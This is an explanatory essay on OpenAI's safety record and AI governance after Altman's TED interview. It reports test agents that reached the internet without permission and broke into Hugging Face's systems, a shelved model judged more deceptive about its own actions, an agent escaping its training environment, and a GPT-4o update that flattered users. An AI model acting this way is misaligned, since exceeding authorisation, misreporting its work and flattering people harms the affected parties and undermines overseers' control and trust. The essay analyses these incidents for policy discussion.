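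Neither of Altman's arguments covers this case. Hugging Face was not using an OpenAI agent, so it had no chance to refuse one. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer could have distrusted it and no public release could have revealed the problem while the stakes were low. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers did have, also took part, but without the protections in their version. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had deliberately left those off to measure the most the models could do. Testing that way makes sense, because a model that refuses to attack reveals little about what someone could do with it after getting round the refusals. But it meant that OpenAI was not applying whatever it had learned from its customers about making agents safe when those lessons were most needed.

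Anderson seems to have been right to ask about shutting things down quickly. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. By the time an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police, without knowing whose models were responsible. Until then, OpenAI could have pointed to a good safety record, partly because the people in charge hadn't understood what was already happening.

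Altman could fairly reply that OpenAI learned from the incident, which it calls a "warning shot", and that the harm was modest. But much of that harm fell on Hugging Face, and it was modest partly because of where the agents happened to look for their answers.

### What OpenAI slowed down

Altman acknowledged "a significant security incident" on social media (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI then slowed some of its own work. It shut down the prototype, encrypted it and kept researchers away from it, and it delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It also imposed strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity", in OpenAI's words. By late August it had promised stricter alignment requirements at every stage of a model's development, better isolation during tests and much more computing power to monitor models'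 written reasoning. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

OpenAI also said it would hold back capabilities when its safeguards needed to catch up. In September Altman went further and said that alignment and safety would now set the pace. At TED he had said that customers would hold OpenAI back by refusing agents they didn't trust. His September claim would require OpenAI to hold itself back, including on work that customers never see.

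Safety soon did set the pace, at least once. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within what it was authorised to do and at reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and Codex in October.

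This is the best evidence that safety can stop a release at OpenAI. It also fits Altman's original argument, because an agent that misleads people about its work is a bad product, and customers would soon have noticed. The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, and a preview of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

Dots launched the day after the cancellation, running on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered better aligned. When Ortiz asked Altman why only Pro subscribers could have one, he said that dots needed a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used them. The second reason is iterative deployment, much as he had described it at TED. But OpenAI credited the wider release in December to more efficient models, and Europeans had waited longer because of regulatory approvals.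 OpenAI chose the model for safety reasons, but computing demands and regulation seem to have had more effect on who could use dots and when.

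## Who now decides how AI is built and released?

In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should create a safety agency to license the most advanced AI work. When Anderson asked whether he still believed that, Altman said he had since "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought it "quite the right policy proposal". But according to Coconote's transcript, he still wanted external safety testing of very advanced models and a system in which "we all get to understand what's being released". He suggested that the companies might design this system themselves. Four weeks later he went further, telling a Senate committee that it would be disastrous for the United States to require government approval before companies released powerful models.

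Outsiders already tested some models, but only with the companies' permission. OpenAI gave groups such as METR early access to certain models, and in 2024 it had agreed to let a US government institute test new ones. On the day of the TED interview, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given testers days for work that used to take months. Testers can find out in a few days what a model does readily, but they will struggle to learn what a determined attacker could make it do.

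### OpenAI's own red lines

When Anderson asked whether OpenAI had drawn red lines, Altman referred him to the company's Preparedness Framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires. OpenAI rates a model "high" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and must have safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, OpenAI rates it "critical" and needs safeguards during development too. A group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

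OpenAI revised the framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the interview. It dropped the two lowest ratings. It also stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, and left that to its ordinary usage rules. That fits what Altman said on stage, where he treated disinformation as a different kind of threat from bioterror and cyberattacks. OpenAI also added some dangers to study, including models that hide their abilities during tests.

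The most important change was a clause that allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do so only after publicly acknowledging the change and judging that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI was candid about competition, but the clause makes its safety limits depend partly on what its least careful rival does.

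### What Washington did

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had made a leap in hacking ability, and the Trump administration began to intervene. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create any mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, contrasts that clause with what the administration did next.

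On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Officials had already tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release.

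The Commerce Department used export controls, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter, immediately and without public consultation. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, considered this at least plausible legally. But the Harvard Law Review points out that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad types a question and gets a reply.

Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it did not think this should become "the long-term default". The White House maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's eventual decision to release, according to Axios's *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic's models were available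 again by 1 July.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Critics with quite different politics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, had predicted that the voluntary programme would become involuntary preapproval, and noted before the end of June that it had. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids the usual rulemaking and accountability.

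Altman therefore got outside scrutiny before release, but it was much closer to the licensing he had given up on than to the testing he asked for. The public did not "all get to understand" what companies were releasing. A licensing agency like the one he proposed in 2023 would at least have had published rules. In mid-October 2026 the administration still hadn't released its framework, and Conner could not find out which models it covered or who had access to it.

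On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is closer to Altman's suggestion that the companies might design a framework. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would check whether AI systems were working as intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in practice nobody can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised self-regulation.

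While Altman was on stage at OpenAI's developer conference, The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. The report gave good reason to doubt that self-regulation would be enough. An auditor could help, but only if someone had to act on the findings.

### A summit or hundreds of millions of users

Anderson thought part of the problem was that every company assumed the race was inevitable. He proposed a small summit of ethicists and technologists to agree on safety limits for the whole world. Altman said that of course he would attend, but that he cared far more about what OpenAI's "hundreds of millions of users want as a whole". He argued that because AI can talk to everyone on Earth, it could learn people's "collective value preference", and a small elite would no longer have to decide for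 them. He gave the example of OpenAI's image generator, whose rules the company had relaxed after finding that users wanted fewer restrictions than the "elites in the room" did.

Anderson replied that the actions of hundreds of millions of people have long had unintended consequences. Altman said, "Also 100 people in a room making a decision." When Anderson added that users can't necessarily see where the next step leads, Altman agreed completely. He hoped AI could make people wiser by asking whether they had considered how what they wanted would affect others, and then leaving the choice to them.

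Two weeks later OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that did almost the opposite. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response.

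This was a fairly direct test of relying on approval, and it went badly. People rate one answer at a time, and a flattering answer is pleasant to read, while the harm comes later or to somebody else. Altman could fairly object that a thumbs-up isn't a considered preference, and that he had meant asking people what they value. But someone at OpenAI would still have to decide which preferences count as considered, and in this case a few experts in a room had been right.

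OpenAI tried the more careful approach in a "collective alignment" study, published in August 2025. It asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank possible answers to questions on which people's values differ, and to explain their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, and looked for disagreements. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI's staff turned the differences into proposed amendments, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others. It rejected, for instance, a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular groups, because of the risk of large-scale manipulation.

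So Altman's forecast that OpenAI would "do more in that direction" came true, on a small scale. The study had one participant for every 700,000 weekly users at the time, which doesn't have to matter if the sample is good. The more serious limitation is that OpenAI chose the questions and made the final decision on the answers. In early 2026 it followed the study with CoVal, a public dataset of criteria for grading a model's replies, based on participants' reasons. CoVal may help researchers train models on what people say they value, but it gives the public no more power over OpenAI.

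OpenAI has supported giving the public such a power, at least in principle, since 2023. That year its leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that they didn't know how to design a mechanism for this. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and "not just" from AI labs, but he still named no mechanism. Meanwhile, something like the summit Anderson had in mind had taken place, though with fewer ethicists. A president and a handful of executives met for a closed-door lunch, which produced the White House accord.

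### The open model

In the interview, Altman promised an open model "near the frontier" that would beat the open models then available. He admitted that OpenAI had been late to act on open models, and that people would use this one in ways he didn't like. OpenAI had held its first community session on the model's design the night before.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger could run on a single data-centre chip and the smaller on a good laptop. Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It concluded that these versions stayed below its "high" threshold.

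The best-known open model when Altman spoke was DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored about 80% against R1's 71.5%, and it was also well ahead in competition mathematics, so Altman kept his promise on reasoning. It was worse at recalling obscure facts, getting about 17% right on a test called SimpleQA against R1's 30%, which is unsurprising for a model less than a fifth of R1's size.

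But by August, competitors had released open models that scored higher. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b 58 points on its overall index, against 59 for DeepSeek's May update of R1 and 64 for a Qwen3 model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in July. OpenAI had the best American open model and probably the most efficient one for its size. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are still Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones.

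Open models also limit what governments can decide. Commerce could make Fable 5 unavailable with a letter because it ran on computers Anthropic controlled, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In the United States, a series of Supreme Court rulings has also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models, according to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

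### Payment for artists

Anderson wanted artists to receive something when a user's prompt named them. Altman said OpenAI's image generator already refused to imitate a living artist by name, though it would imitate a studio or a movement. He thought a scheme that paid artists who opted in would be "a good thing to explore". Parts of such a scheme now exist, mainly in music. In October 2025, Universal Music and the AI song generator Udio agreed on a licensed service that would pay artists who chose to take part. The same month, Altman promised to try sharing revenue from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, with rights holders who let users generate their characters. But rights holders are often companies, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have a general scheme that pays an individual artist each time a user asks for their style.

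### From "people slow things down all the time" to agreed limits

Anderson, picking up on a talk the technology critic Tristan Harris had given that week, asked Altman whether he and his peers could agree to slow down. Altman said companies already delayed things all the time because a product wasn't ready or safe. He added that most of them talked to each other, with one exception he wouldn't name, and that he thought all of them cared a lot about safety. He then moved on to OpenAI's looser rules for images without saying whether the companies could agree to slow down. Individual delays don't amount to an agreement, because a company that waits has no assurance that its rivals will wait too.

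By September 2026 Altman had changed his position. That month he backed a call for a slowdown from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Altman also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer had evidently made the danger harder to treat as theoretical. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, cited by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. The poll is at least some evidence of a collective preference, though Altman had expected to learn that preference from ChatGPT's users.

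On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They treat such limits as a condition for continuing to build smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

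They gave two main arguments. The first is that an AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). People could hardly correct a system whose decisions they couldn't follow. The second argument is about competition. When an agent escaped from its training environment in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it says had "a real competitive cost". Shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. OpenAI's 2025 clause about competitors addressed the same problem by letting OpenAI lower its standards to match a rival's, whereas the new proposal would hold everyone to the same standards.

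Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal does suggest perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores a week earlier.

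Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the equivalent figures for Anthropic's models and said he was eager to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity does not account for this later stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and carry out tasks.

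OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. They show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between, including models that reason before they answer. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If that also applied to the leading companies, which Ivanov stresses is far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

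Scores would also be hard to compare across companies. Mowshowitz notes that they depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces, so two companies could report different numbers for equally capable models. Companies could exploit this to game the measure. As for the third objection, a company at its perplexity limit would have a strong incentive to put its spare effort into reinforcement learning. Perplexity could still be one measure among several, as Pachocki proposed, and halving the speed of progress would be a large effect if the aim is to gain time for safety research. But perplexity alone would be a poor basis for deciding when AI has become too capable to control.

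David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has a more basic objection to slowing down, which he made in response to a related plan from Amodei. In November Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. He had been much happier with the White House accord, under which he said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

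The charge has some force against mandatory assessments and audits, which a company worth a trillion dollars can afford more easily than a start-up. It is weaker against a limit on capability, which would stop the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. Altman and Brockman have mostly avoided the question of enforcement by not saying who would do it. If rivals don't trust each other's figures, somebody will have to inspect their training runs, and the obvious candidate is a government body much like the agency Altman proposed in 2023.
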